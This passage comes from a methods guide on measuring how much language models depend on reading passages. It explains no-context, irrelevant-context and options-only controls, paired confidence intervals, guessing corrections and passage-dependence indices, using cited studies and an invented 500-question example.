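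Chen, Cheng and colleagues compared masking with other controls on 435 facts from web pages. They tested two small models, Ordinary and Curriculum, which they had trained on the same data in different orders. The figures give the share of cases in which the model ranked the correct answer token first, rather than the usual accuracy on whole answers.

| Text supplied with the question | Cases | Ordinary | Curriculum |
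|---|---|---|---|
| Passage containing the fact | 435 | 45.1% | 42.1% |
| Only the minimal source of the fact | 435 | 54.0% | 52.4% |
| Passage with the source masked | 435 | 19.3% | 15.6% |
| Shuffled context | 435 | 11.7% | 8.5% |
| None | 241 | 10.8% | 7.5% |

Both models scored 7 to 8 points higher with the masked passage than with the shuffled one, so the text around the fact evidently helped. It is unclear from the paper whether "shuffled" means jumbled words or exchanged passages. The last row covers only the 241 questions that made sense without a passage, so it isn't directly comparable with the others. The facts were ones that the models tended to get wrong in the original web text, so all the scores are lower than they would be for a random sample.

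Distractor documents suit benchmarks in which a model must find the answer among several texts. In *Mixing Matters*, Behera, Solanki and Anand (2026) used prompts with one answer-bearing document and nine distractors to study how the position of the evidence affects accuracy. In a calibration run on 200 questions, their main model scored 0.095 without the answer-bearing document and 0.650 with only that document. On 800 questions, the scores were 0.091 and 0.640.

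The lower figure is an irrelevant-context score, not a no-context score, because the distractors are still in the prompt. The upper figure is the score with the right document alone. The model failed on about 35% of the questions even then, so a score of 0.60 with all ten documents would mean that the distractors reduced its accuracy very little. Part of any difference between those two scores could come from length, since the ten-document prompt is much longer. Rearranging the distractors changed accuracy by at most 0.023.

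### An early version with random words

In their 2018 study, Kaushik and Lipton trained and tested the specialised neural networks of the time on corrupted versions of five popular reading benchmarks. For the "passage-only" version, they kept the passage and its answer but assigned a random question. For the "question-only" version, they kept the question and used random words to corrupt the passage.

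The second label is misleading. Many of these models could answer only by selecting something from the passage, so for those tasks Kaushik and Lipton kept the answer candidates, placed them at random positions and filled the rest with gibberish. The input therefore still contained the correct answer, but not the sentences that supported it. By the definitions used here, this is neither a no-context condition nor a clean irrelevant-context one.

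| Benchmark (model) | Full input | "Question-only" | "Passage-only" |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, F1 score (QANet) | 79.1 | 4.0 | 14.8 |
| CNN (Gated Attention Reader) | 77.8% | 25.6% | 38.3% |
| Who-did-What, strict (Gated Attention Reader) | 67.0% | 41.8% | 52.2% |
| Who-did-What, relaxed (Gated Attention Reader) | 69.1% | 50.0% | 50.6% |
| Children's Book Test, names (Gated Attention Reader) | 74.9% | 50.6% | 40.8% |
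| Children's Book Test, common nouns (Gated Attention Reader) | 70.7% | 54.0% | 36.7% |
| Children's Book Test, names (memory network) | 35.0% | 29.1% | 24.1% |
| Children's Book Test, common nouns (memory network) | 37.6% | 32.4% | 24.4% |
| Children's Book Test, verbs (memory network) | 52.5% | 55.7% | 36.0% |
| Children's Book Test, prepositions (memory network) | 55.2% | 56.9% | 30.1% |

In the Children's Book Test, a model reads 20 sentences from a story and picks one of ten candidates to fill a gap in the next sentence. For verbs and prepositions, the memory network did slightly better without the story than with it. This makes sense because the grammar of a sentence often determines which preposition fits.

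CNN consists of news articles and summary sentences with a name removed. The benchmark replaces all names with anonymous markers, so knowing the people in the news shouldn't help. Kaushik and Lipton considered it the most carefully designed of the fill-in-the-gap benchmarks they tested. Even so, the accuracy of 25.6% is far above the 4% or so expected from guessing among an article's 26 candidates on average. Kaushik and Lipton don't say whether each marker appeared as often in the gibberish as in the article. If it did, a model could have gained points by choosing the most frequent marker. A new control should include each candidate exactly once to prevent this.

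On SQuAD, the model had to find the beginning and end of an answer in a string of random words, and it got only 0.6% of the answers exactly right. Kaushik and Lipton attribute this result to the format, which requires a model to select a span of the passage. Because of that requirement, the score is weak evidence of how many questions a well-informed reader could answer from memory, even though it looks like the strongest evidence that a benchmark needs its passages.

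The fifth benchmark, bAbI, has 20 tasks with computer-generated stories. On one task, the model scored 91% with only the question and 93% with both the question and the story. On 14 tasks, it scored above 50% when a random question replaced the real one, and on one of these it scored higher with the random question (60%) than with the real one (39%).

Kaushik and Lipton also tested how much of each story the Children's Book Test requires. They gave a second version of the memory network either all 20 sentences or only the last one. With the full story and the last sentence respectively, accuracy was 22.6% and 22.8% for names, 48.8% and 45.0% for verbs, and 34.1% and 37.9% for prepositions. Accuracy fell more for common nouns, from 31.6% to 24.8%. A benchmark can therefore depend on its passages but require a model to use little of them, and replacing whole passages would not reveal this.

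### The procedure

For an ordinary benchmark with one passage per question or group of questions, the following steps produce an easy irrelevant-context control.

1. List the distinct passages. Questions that share a passage move together, because swapping passages among them would change nothing.
2. Sort the passages into groups of the same genre and similar length, counted in the model's own tokens.
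3. Shuffle each group once, then give the questions of each passage the next passage in the list. The questions of the last passage get the first one.
4. Screen every new pair for accidental answers, and move on to the next passage in the list where one turns up.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with the passages two, three, four and five places further on, so that each question gets five different replacements.
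6. Run the full-context prompt with nothing changed except the passage.
7. Log the responses as in the no-context run.

Shifting the passages along the list ensures that no question keeps its own passage, whereas a random shuffle leaves one passage in its original place on average, however long the list is. The chance that at least one stays in place is about 1 − 1/e, or 63%. This hardly matters in a benchmark of 1,000 passages, but with 40 passages an average of 2.5% would stay in place, enough to raise the control score by a point or two.

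If the passages in a group still differ in length, a researcher can cut the longer ones at the end of a sentence or join two short ones. The replacement passage should also match the original's genre, because replacing a children's story with a news report creates an odd pairing of passage and question in addition to removing the evidence.

### Screening for accidental answers

Shaier and colleagues did not screen their random passages because they thought it unlikely that one would contain relevant information. Skipping this check is reasonable when the questions are about a particular story. It is riskier when the questions test general knowledge, when all the benchmark's passages cover one subject, or when the replacement passage is on the same topic as the original.

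The first check is to search the new passage for the correct answer and its paraphrases. Li, Rawat and colleagues did this for TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with many alternative wordings of each answer. They kept passages that contained none of these wordings as hard irrelevant text.

A word search can accept texts that don't support the answer and miss texts that do. When they searched for relevant passages, they found that many texts contained the answer's words without supporting the answer, so they added a check on word overlap with the question and a model trained to judge logical entailment. For this control, missing a text that supports the answer is the more serious error. Suppose the question about slow-boiling eggs comes with a text explaining that cooks in the Andes rely on pressure cookers because water there never gets hot enough. The text mentions neither eggs nor a boiling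 point, but a reader could infer the answer from it.

A strong language model can catch such cases, but if it has already learned the answer, it may report support that isn't in the passage. Asking it to quote the sentence that gives the answer makes its judgments easy to check. A person should also read a sample of the pairs. Recording which replacements mention a wrong option is useful too, since these mentions can lower the score.

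Researchers have to do all screening of replacement passages before the test, without looking at the tested model's answers. If they discard a passage because the model answered correctly, they remove lucky guesses and answers the model already knew, as well as leaks. The control score would then fall towards zero for any benchmark.

### Repeated draws and abstentions

Averaging over several replacement passages per question reduces the influence of any one passage, which may happen to favour option B. The extra runs don't add new questions, though. Fasolino's 147 runs per condition came from 37 distinct questions, so the study based its margins of error on the 37. Likewise, 100 questions with five replacements each still count as 100 questions.

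A model given an irrelevant passage may reply that the passage doesn't contain the answer, which is correct but scores zero. As in the no-context control, the main run should require the model to choose an answer, with the same wording in every condition. If the benchmark's usual prompt includes an instruction to use only the passage, that instruction has to be removed from the full-context run too.

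If the model is meant for a system that should answer only from its documents, a second run can allow abstention and count it as the right response. The two scores need separate names and should never be averaged. On the same 147 replies, Fasolino's model would get 0% for correct answers and 100% for correct abstentions.

Both runs need questions with known correct answers. Existing sets of unanswerable questions, such as those in SQuAD 2.0, already pair questions with irrelevant passages, but they don't include the answers. Shaier and colleagues avoided these sets because they couldn't score whether a model that answered anyway knew the fact or made it up.

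## Comparing scores across conditions

Once a model has answered every question in all three conditions, the simplest comparison is to subtract one condition's accuracy from another's. All the calculations here use an invented test of 500 four-option questions, five on each of 100 passages. The prompts require the model to choose an option for every question.

| Condition | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
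| Full context | 410 | 82% |
| No context | 230 | 46% |
| Irrelevant context | 205 | 41% |

The context gain is accuracy with the full context minus accuracy in a control condition. It is 36 points against the no-context control and 41 points against the irrelevant-context control. Both figures are correct, so reporting "the context gain" without naming the control is ambiguous by five points.

### The margin of error

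Every question appears in both conditions, so each one falls into one of four groups.

| | Correct without passage | Wrong without passage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct with passage | 215 | 195 | 410 |
| Wrong with passage | 15 | 75 | 90 |
| Total | 230 | 270 | 500 |

Only the questions that changed affect the gain: (195 − 15) / 500 = 0.36.

To find the margin of error, give each question a difference d. It is 1 if the model was right only with the passage, −1 if it was right only without it, and 0 otherwise. The mean of d is the gain. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives the paired standard error for two models on the same questions, and the same formula works for one model in two conditions:

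SE = √[ Σ(d − 0.36)² / (n − 1) / n ] = √[ 145.2 / 499 / 500 ] ≈ 0.024

The 95% confidence interval is 1.96 standard errors either side of the gain, or 31.3 to 40.7 points. If the researcher ignored the pairing and treated the two scores as coming from different sets of questions, the margin would grow from 4.7 to 5.5 points. Pairing narrows the interval because a question that is easy in one condition tends to be easy in the other, and subtracting one score from the other removes that shared difficulty.

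McNemar's test uses the same two counts. If the passage made no difference, the 210 questions that changed would be equally likely to change in either direction, so about 105 would go each way. The test statistic is

(195 − 15)² / (195 + 15) ≈ 154.

With no real effect, it would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time, so luck can't explain this gain.

The test is more useful for small differences, such as the 25-question gap between the two controls. Suppose the irrelevant passage turned 40 correct answers wrong and 15 wrong answers right. The statistic is then 11.4, which is strong evidence that irrelevant text lowers this model's score. If it instead turned 100 correct answers wrong and 75 wrong answers right, the net loss and both accuracies would be the same, but the statistic would be only 3.6 and the interval would run from slightly below zero to about 10 points.

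### Questions that share a passage

The interval above treats the 500 questions as independent, but a model that misunderstands a passage may get all five of its questions wrong. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, points out that RACE, SQuAD and other reading benchmarks have this structure, and recommends clustered standard errors, a technique from the social sciences. One way to write the calculation is

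SE = √(ΣT²) / n,

where T is the sum of (d − 0.36) over all the questions on one passage. If all five questions on a passage go from wrong to right, T is 5 × 0.64 = 3.2 and contributes 10.2 to the sum. Counted separately, the same five questions would contribute only 2.0.

The interval widens as the correlation between the differences for two questions on the same passage increases. With five questions per passage, the variance is multiplied by about 1 + 4 × the correlation.

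| Correlation within a passage | Standard error | 95% interval for the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.4 points | 31.3 to 40.7 |
| 0.2 | 3.2 points | 29.7 to 42.3 |
| 1 | 5.4 points | 25.4 to 46.6 |

In the last row, the 500 questions carry no more information than 100 would. A researcher can't calculate the correlation from the four paired counts alone, and so has to record which passage each question belongs to.

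Resampling gives a similar interval without a formula. A program draws 100 passages at random, with replacement, takes all their questions in both conditions and calculates the gain. It repeats this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. The software library *evalci* (2026) resamples whole groups this way, both for questions on a shared passage and for repeated answers to one question. A third option is a mixed-effects model, which usually assumes the same correlation within every passage. That assumption is doubtful if some passages have nearly duplicate questions and others don't.

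*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40% to 60% too small. If a standard error is 50% too small, the confidence interval based on it is half as wide as it should be.

### Correcting for guessing

A model that knows none of the answers still gets about 125 of the 500 questions right. The usual chance correction assumes that the model either knows an answer or guesses at random among the options. If it knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest with chance g of success, its accuracy is A = k + (1 − k)g. Solving for k gives

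k = (A − g) / (1 − g).

Corrected for guessing, the no-context score is (0.46 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.28, or 140 known answers. The model guessed on the other 360 questions and should have got about 90 of them right. So about 90 of the 230 correct answers are probably luck, enough to mislead anyone who deletes every question a model answers correctly without its passage.

The same correction gives 76% for the full-context score and 21% for the irrelevant-context score. The corrected context gain over the no-context control is 76 − 28 = 48 points. This is larger than the raw gain of 36 points because lucky guesses raise the no-context score more than the full-context score.

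The know-or-guess assumption is rarely quite true. Suppose a model can rule out two of the four options on every question and then guesses between the other two. It scores 50%, and the formula counts a third of the answers as known, although the model isn't sure of any. Tempting wrong options lower k and can push it below zero. The right value of g can also be uncertain. On a yes-or-no test where 60% of the answers are "yes", an accuracy of 70% gives k = 40% if the model guesses evenly, but 25% if it says "yes" whenever it doesn't know.

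### The 215 questions answered correctly both times

The same assumption can help to interpret the paired counts. Suppose that whatever the model knows without the passage it also knows with it. Then there are 140 questions it can answer either way, 240 it can answer only with the passage (380 − 140), and 120 it can't answer in either condition. Suppose also that on a third of those 120 it makes the same guess both times, and on the rest it guesses afresh. The expected counts match the example exactly:

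| Model's knowledge | Questions | Right both times | Right only with passage | Right only without | Wrong both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the answer without the passage | 140 | 140 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Knows it only with the passage | 240 | 60 | 180 | 0 | 0 |
| Never knows it | 120 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 75 |
| Total | 500 | 215 | 195 | 15 | 75 |

On this account, the 215 questions that the model got right both times include 60 where it guessed correctly without the passage and then found the answer in the text, and 15 where it guessed correctly both times. On the remaining 140, it could have read the answer in the passage, relied only on what it already knew, or used both. The counts would be the same in all three cases. The counts also don't show which questions belong to which group, although asking each question several times without the passage would separate most of the lucky guesses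 from stable answers.

This comparison therefore doesn't show whether the model read the passage for these 215 questions, so a researcher can't count them all as evidence that it didn't.

### Gains, losses and missed questions

It is also useful to compute full-context accuracy on only the questions the model missed without the passage. In the example, the model missed 270 questions without the passage and got 195 of them (72%) right with it. Guessing again at random on those 270 would have got about 68 right, so guessing doesn't explain most of the 195, and the obvious explanation is that the model used the passage.

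Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, call this figure residual accuracy. They studied tests in which a model reads the log of an AI agent's failed task and identifies the step that caused the failure. They compared models that saw the log with simple predictors that saw only part of it, and expressed the difference in accuracy as

difference = gains − losses.

Gains are the share of all questions that only the full-input model gets right, and losses are the share that only the partial-input predictor gets right. In the reading example, gains minus losses is 39% − 3% = 36 points.

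In one of their results, GPT-4.1 and a classifier that saw only the words of the current step each found 82 of 163 errors, but only 36 were the same errors. Each found 46 that the other missed. The difference in accuracy was zero, while GPT-4.1's residual accuracy was 57%.

Residual accuracy can also make a model look too good, because it leaves out the losses. On 168 logs from a video-analysis agent, GPT-4.1 found 27 of the 45 errors missed by a rule that always blamed the final step, a residual accuracy of 60%. But it also missed 39 errors that the rule caught, so its overall accuracy was 7 points lower than the rule's. In a reading test, losses can come from lucky guesses in the control, as most of the 15 probably do here, or from passages that confuse the model. A large number of losses is a reason to read those passages.

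### Passage-dependence indices

School-test researchers faced the same problem in the 1970s and developed indices for single questions, based on the share of pupils who answered correctly. Liang (2019), in *Passage Dependence of Multiple-Choice Items in Reading Comprehension*, traces the idea to Pyrczak, who in 1972 subtracted the share correct without the passage from the chance level. Tuinman (1973–74) objected that this ignores how pupils do with the passage, and proposed

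PDI = 1 − (share correct without the passage / share correct with it).

Suppose 50% of pupils answer each of two questions correctly without the passage. With the passage, 90% answer the first correctly, but 50% answer the second correctly. Pyrczak's index is −0.25 for both questions, whereas Tuinman's is 0.44 for the first and 0 for the second. Tuinman tested 9,451 pupils on five standardised reading tests and found average scores of 32% to 50% without the passages, against a chance level of 25%.

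Hanna and Oaster (1978–79) added a third index. The choice of index seems to have mattered little for ranking questions. Hastings (1983), in *The Relationship of Passage Independent and Passage Dependent Test Items*, ranked the 60 questions of a school reading test by all three indices and a fourth index of his own. The rankings were so similar that he used Pyrczak's, the simplest, for most of his analyses.

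Similar rankings don't show where to draw the line between good and bad questions. Tuinman's index makes this harder because it doesn't correct for guessing. If every pupil answers a four-option question correctly with the passage and all of them guess without it, the question depends completely on its passage, yet its index is only 0.75. Liang classed questions as high if they reached the test's average index, 0.37, and low if they didn't. Using the average as the cut-off will label some questions low in almost any test, however good the test is.

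Tuinman's index for the whole invented test is 1 − 0.46 / 0.82 = 0.44. Correcting both scores for guessing raises it to 1 − 0.28 / 0.76 = 0.63, which means that the model needed the passage for 63% of the questions it answered correctly without guessing in the full-context condition. The index is informative for a single question only with many test-takers or many runs, because one answer per condition from one model can only give 0, 1 or an undefined value.

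### When averages stay the same and answers change

A researcher who finds the same accuracy in both controls may conclude that irrelevant text doesn't affect the model. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, tested this kind of conclusion with text that carries no information. They generated 10,000 pseudo-words from random letters and combined them into ten contexts of 10,000 tokens each. They then put these contexts before questions from four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions on many subjects), GPQA (graduate-level science questions), Humanity's Last Exam (very hard expert questions) and SimpleQA (short factual questions). These benchmarks test knowledge and reasoning, and their questions have no passages.

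One answer per question would not distinguish an effect of the context from ordinary randomness in the model's output. Zhang and colleagues therefore asked each question 20 times without context and twice with each of the ten contexts, which also makes 20. For question i, the change Δᵢ is its average accuracy with the contexts minus its accuracy without them. Instability is the average size of this change, whatever its direction:

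instability = (|Δ₁| + |Δ₂| + … + |Δ_N|) / N

If accuracy falls from 90% to 50% on one question and rises from 30% to 70% on another, the average change is zero but the instability is 40%.

This formula gives a positive number even if the context has no effect, because it takes absolute values, so random differences don't cancel out. If a model answers a question correctly half the time in either condition, then by chance, the accuracy of two batches of 20 answers will differ by an average of 12.5 percentage points. To estimate this noise floor, the researchers ran 1,000 mock experiments in which they drew both the "context" and "no-context" answers from the real no-context answers. They then subtracted the average instability in these experiments from the observed instability.

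| Model and benchmark | Average change | Observed instability | Noise floor | Corrected instability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, MMLU-Pro | 0.0 | 6.5% | 2.2% | 4.3% |
| GPT-5.5, GPQA | +0.6 | 9.5% | 4.6% | 4.9% |
| Grok 4.20, GPQA | +0.6 | 10.6% | 4.0% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPQA | +8.5 | 16.4% | 2.8% | 13.6% |

The first three rows show most clearly that the average can stay stable while individual answers change. The 13.6% in the last row is the highest in the study, but the average also rose by 8.5 points, so much of that instability comes from a general improvement rather than changes that cancelled out.

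The corrected figures are more likely to be too low than too high. Random noise sometimes offsets a real change, so subtracting the whole noise floor tends to remove too much. Averaging over the ten contexts also hides cases where one context helps with a question and another hurts.

The changes were concentrated in a minority of questions. For GPT-4.1 on MMLU-Pro, accuracy on the worst-affected tenth of questions fell by an average of 19.7 points after noise correction. The affected questions also differed between models. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between two models' changes was 0.00, so a list of unstable questions from one model is little use for another. Having GPT-4.1 reason step by step before answering cut its instability on MMLU-Pro from 4.3% to 1.3%.

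The effect could be larger in reading controls. Zhang and colleagues found that changes tended to be somewhat larger on questions where the model was already uncertain, and a model without the right passage is often uncertain. But they didn't test whether this happens in reading controls, so a researcher would have to measure it for each benchmark. Their study used 20 answers per condition. A researcher with five replacement passages per question could match that by running the model four times with each passage and 20 times without one.

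### Floor and ceiling effects

Scores can't go below 0% or above 100%, which limits how much a condition can change them. GPT-4.1 had an instability of only 1.0% on Humanity's Last Exam, but it answered just 3.8% of the questions correctly without added text. Zhang and colleagues note that its instability may be low partly because it had few correct answers to lose.

Behera and colleagues got scores near both limits of the scale when they moved the answer-bearing document to different positions in a prompt. Their smallest Transformer (the standard design for language models) answered 0.9% of questions correctly even when given that document alone, so the document's position could hardly affect the score. On an artificial search task, two models of a rival design scored 100% wherever the answer was. Position may not have affected these models, or the task may have been too easy to show an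 effect.

The same limits affect comparisons of context gains between models. Suppose a second model scores 96% on the invented test with the passages and 70% without them. Its gain is 26 points, 10 less than the first model's, although it does better in both conditions. It had only 30 points left to gain. One remedy is to divide the gain by the room for improvement:

(A(full) − A(control)) / (1 − A(control))

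The ratio is 0.67 for the first model and 0.87 for the second. It is the same with raw and chance-corrected scores, because the correction multiplies its numerator and denominator by the same factor. The ratio becomes unreliable when the control score is close to 100%, since it then depends on very few questions.

Comparing two models also requires an interval for the difference between their gains. It isn't enough that one gain is statistically significant and the other isn't. In the study by Behera and colleagues, one model scored 2.7 points higher when the evidence came first than when it came in the middle, and the interval excluded zero. A related model scored 0.8 points higher, and its interval included zero. The difference between the two gains was 1.9 points, with an interval from −0.6 to 4.4, so the study does not establish that the models differ.

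### Showing that a score is at chance

A no-context score that is "not significantly above chance" doesn't prove that the model was guessing, though researchers often report it as if it did. With few questions, even a score well above chance can fail to reach significance. If a model gets 13 of 40 four-option questions right, its 32.5% is not significantly above 25%. But the 95% interval runs from about 20% to 48%, so the model might be guessing on every question, or it might know a quarter of the answers and guess the rest.

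To show that a score is at chance, a researcher has to rule out differences large enough to matter. The usual method is an equivalence test, and *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses one with bounds fixed in advance. For a four-option test, the bounds might be 20% and 30%. The score counts as equivalent to chance only if its whole 90% confidence interval lies between them. (The 90% interval corresponds to two one-sided tests at the 5% level.)

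The two standards can lead to different conclusions about real scores. GLM-4-Plus scored 27.6% on the 503 questions of LongBench v2 without the documents. That is not significantly above chance, but its 90% interval runs from 24.3% to 30.9%, so it narrowly fails the equivalence test with these bounds. Llama-3.1-8B scored 25.8%, with an interval from 22.6% to 29.0%, and passes the equivalence test.

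Even if a model guesses on every question, a test needs about 640 independent questions to have an 80% chance of passing with bounds of five points either way. A test with 40 questions has almost no chance of passing. If some questions share a passage, the test needs even more of them.

### What to report

A reader should be able to repeat the comparison from the published figures. A report should state:

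- the model version, the exact prompts and settings for each condition, and how the replacement passages were chosen;
- the number of questions and of distinct passages, with the chance level or majority baseline;
- the number correct in each condition, with refusals and invalid answers shown separately;
- the context gain against each control, with a confidence interval that allows for shared passages;
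- all four paired counts, so that gains, losses and accuracy on missed questions are visible;
- chance-corrected scores next to the raw ones, with the value used for guessing;
- the number of runs and replacement passages per question, and the instability with its noise floor if there were enough runs to estimate it;
- the equivalence bounds, and when the researcher chose them, for any claim that a score is at chance;
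- every comparison made, including those that showed nothing.

The last item matters because 20 comparisons at the 5% level produce one false positive on average when no real differences exist. *evalci* corrects for this across every pair of models, not only the pairs a researcher wants to publish.

Another useful check is to run the full-context condition twice and analyse the two runs as if they were different conditions. The gain should be close to zero, and a clear difference means there is an error in the procedure.

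For the invented test, with a correlation of 0.2 within passages, the main result would read:

The model answered 410 of 500 four-option questions correctly with the passage, 230 without it and 205 with an irrelevant passage. Random guessing would get about 125 right. Accuracy was 36 percentage points higher with the passage than in the no-context control (95% interval 30 to 42, allowing for the fact that the questions share 100 passages). The model answered 195 questions correctly only with the passage, 15 only without it, 215 in both conditions and 75 in neither. We would expect about 90 of the 230 correct answers without the passage to be lucky guesses.

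## Why models answer correctly without the passage

In the invented test of 500 questions, the model answered about 140 more questions correctly without the passages than luck would explain. The no-context score doesn't show how the model did this. To find out, a researcher needs further tests in which the possible explanations predict different results.

| Explanation | Further test | Result that supports it |
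|---|---|---|
| Clues in the options | Show the options without the question | Accuracy stays above chance, and altering the suspected clue alters the answer |
| Inference about the missing text | Have the model write the text it thinks is missing, then answer from that | The model's own version helps more than one it wrote for another question |
| General knowledge | Ask for the same fact in new words, without options | The answer stays correct |
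| Memory of the passage | Search the training data, or check the model for signs that it has seen the text | The passage turns up, or the model reproduces details that the question doesn't contain |
| Memory of the test item | Make the options identical or blank | The model still picks the correct letter |

Several explanations can apply to the same question, so evidence for one doesn't rule out the others.

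### Clues in the options

The choices-only condition removes the question as well as the passage. *Artifacts or Abduction* (Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger, 2024) tested four open models this way on three four-option benchmarks: ARC (school science), MMLU, and HellaSwag, where a model picks the most plausible continuation of a short description. The models scored significantly above the majority baseline in 11 of the 12 combinations. The largest gap was on HellaSwag, where LLaMA-2 70B scored 58.5%, about 33 points above the baseline.

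People wrote HellaSwag's correct answers and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so Balepur and colleagues suggest that a difference in style may give the correct answer away. That would be an artifact, since style has nothing to do with the common sense that HellaSwag is meant to test.

*No Question, No Passage, No Problem* (2025) removes both the passage and the question from five multiple-choice reading benchmarks. Commercial models still consistently beat the majority baselines, with no worked examples in the prompt.

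Running the choices-only condition alongside the no-context control shows how much each part of the input adds. Suppose the model in the invented test scores 33% from the options alone. Accuracy rises from 25% (chance) to 33% with the options, 46% when the question is added, and 82% when the passage is added. The question's 13 points come from both knowledge and clues that work only with the question, such as the boys' names among the options for Mina's sister. Knowledge could account for more than 13 points, because once the model sees the question, it may use knowledge to answer items it previously got right from a clue in the options.

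A clue to the correct answer may lie in a single option or in the contrast between options. To separate these, Balepur and colleagues showed the models one option at a time, without the question, and had them label it true or false. They converted the labels into a score comparable with four-way accuracy. A model gets 1/2 if it labels two options true, including the correct one, because it would have to guess between them. It gets 1/4 if it labels nothing true, and 0 if it labels only incorrect options true.

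On ARC and MMLU, the models did worse when they saw one option at a time than when they saw all four together. Comparing the options must therefore have helped them, just as it helps a person pick out the only even number in a list of odd ones. On HellaSwag, two of the three models did better with one option at a time. This fits the suspicion about style, although the long HellaSwag options may also have made the four-option prompt harder to handle.

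Models that reason at length before answering are better at using the options to find the answer. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, compared 27 models on 15 benchmarks. When the models saw only the options, the weakest reasoning model scored higher than the strongest of the others. The best reasoning model, Qwen3 32B, scored 13 points above chance. Harder wrong options didn't prevent this, because after correction for guessing, reasoning models still gained more from the ten options of MMLU-Pro than the other models gained from the four options of the easier MMLU. An older model's options-only score is therefore a poor guide to how well a newer model can do with only the options.

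Raman and colleagues also describe two tests for whether a model relies on the options when it can see the question. In the first, the model reasons about the question and writes an answer before it sees any options, then must choose a letter as soon as it sees them. In the no-context control, this would distinguish a model that can explain why eggs boil slowly in the mountains from one that needs the options to find the answer.

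Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the answer options before reasoning than when they had to produce the answer themselves. Picking the option closest to a wrong calculation explains only part of this gain. It happened in about 23% of the cases where a reasoning model was right with the options and wrong without them. The two-stage test works best with models such as Qwen3, whose reasoning a user can switch off, because many reasoning models can't be stopped from reasoning again once the options appear.

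In the second test, Raman and colleagues replaced one option in each four-option question with "none of the above". It replaced the correct answer in a quarter of the questions and a wrong answer in the rest. When models saw only the options, reasoning models had led the others by 12.6 points, and this change cut the lead to 5.3. Part of the drop occurred because the reasoning models overused the new option. They chose it 56% of the time, although it was correct only 25% of the time, and they often treated the task as a trick question in their written reasoning. Researchers who use this test should report how often the model picks "none of the above".

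*Choices Speak Louder than Questions* (2026) uses a score that aims to isolate how much the question shifts a model's probabilities for the options. A researcher could apply the same idea to a passage by recording each option's probability before and after adding the text. This could reveal the passage's effect even when the model chooses the same answer both times.

### Inference about the missing text

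A choices-only score can be above chance without an artifact. The bakery item's options include baking flatbread and borrowing yeast from a neighbour. Even without the question, a reader can tell that they belong to a story about a baker who has run short of supplies. This inference uses the meaning of the words and some knowledge of bakeries, so it would work on a new test, whereas a clue such as the length of the correct option works only if the test's writers share a habit. Here the inference recovers the theme but not the answer, because all four options fit the story.

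Balepur and colleagues tested whether models can benefit from inferring the question from the answer options. A model saw the options, wrote a question to match them, and then answered that question. For comparison, the same model was given the options with a random question from the benchmark instead. The models did better with their own questions in 11 of 12 comparisons. This suggests that the inferred questions carried useful information, although the random questions may also have misled the models.

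They then read a sample of the questions LLaMA had written for ARC. In 43 cases, the model had reached the correct answer and one of the options answered the question it had written. In 42% of these, the question had the same meaning as the original, though never the same wording. When the model reached a wrong answer, its question never matched. Inferring a question seems to have helped mainly when it matched the original. A person with access to Google who answered the inferred questions that made sense but didn't match scored only 29%, against 25% for guessing.

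It is less certain that models do this when they see the options and pick a letter. The questions that LLaMA and the other models answered correctly by the two methods overlapped only moderately, with agreement averaging 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

*No Question, No Passage, No Problem* tests two explicit strategies on reading benchmarks: eliminating wrong options one by one, and inferring a passage that would justify an option. Both came close to the ordinary choices-only accuracy. The paper takes this as a sign of genuine reasoning rather than artifacts alone. Similar averages are weak evidence for this, because two methods can reach the same score by answering different questions correctly. Agreement on individual questions would be better evidence.

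The written reasoning of newer models is another source of evidence. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, tested 12 models on ARC, MMLU and the graduate-level SuperGPQA. GPT-5 answered 55.7% of the ARC questions correctly from the options alone. Letting the models reason first raised accuracy from the options alone in 15 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark, and making GPT-5 Mini reason for longer helped only slightly. More reasoning helped more often when the models also had the question.

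The researchers sorted 180 reasoning traces, from three models on ARC, by strategy:

- recalling facts about the options;
- discarding options that state something false, such as that spiders eat grass;
- noticing what the options have in common, for example that three of them are non-renewable resources;
- guessing the missing question;
- following a shallow cue, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number.

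Shallow cues were more common when the model failed than when it succeeded. When a trace contained a guess at the question, the guess matched the original in 83% of the successes and 9% of the failures.

This difference has two possible explanations. The model may have guessed the question first and then found the answer, or it may have chosen an option for some other reason and then written a question to fit it. In the second case, a question written for the correct option would also tend to resemble the original. The two-step experiment from 2024 provides stronger evidence on this point because the model wrote the question before it chose an answer.

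The traces could also be misleading, so Balepur and colleagues tested them. GPT-5 could predict the chosen answer from a trace more than 90% of the time, and the traces mentioned clues the researchers had planted, such as duplicate options. The researchers treat the traces as soft evidence, which seems right.

Altering an option gives more direct evidence. One ARC question asks whether a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan or a glass bottle would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction (one that gives off heat). Given only the options, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the car engine, reasoning in its trace that it was the only one not found in a kitchen. The researchers then replaced "car engine" with "gas stove", which is still the correct answer, and Gemini picked the glass bottle as the odd one out. This shows that the model had been following the cue described in its trace. This is a single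 question, but researchers can test any suspected clue by changing it, keeping the correct answer correct, and checking whether the model's choice changes.

A reading benchmark could test whether models usefully infer the missing passage by giving a model the question and options, having it write a short version of the passage, and having it answer from that. In a comparison run, the model would answer from a passage it wrote for a different question. If the passage written for the question raises accuracy more, the inference is useful. Comparing the invented passages with the real ones could also show whether the model has seen the text. It could infer a story about a baker without supplies, but reproducing details from the real passage, such as a village called Orla and a card in the window about resting bread, would suggest that it had seen the text.

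### People who answered without the passages

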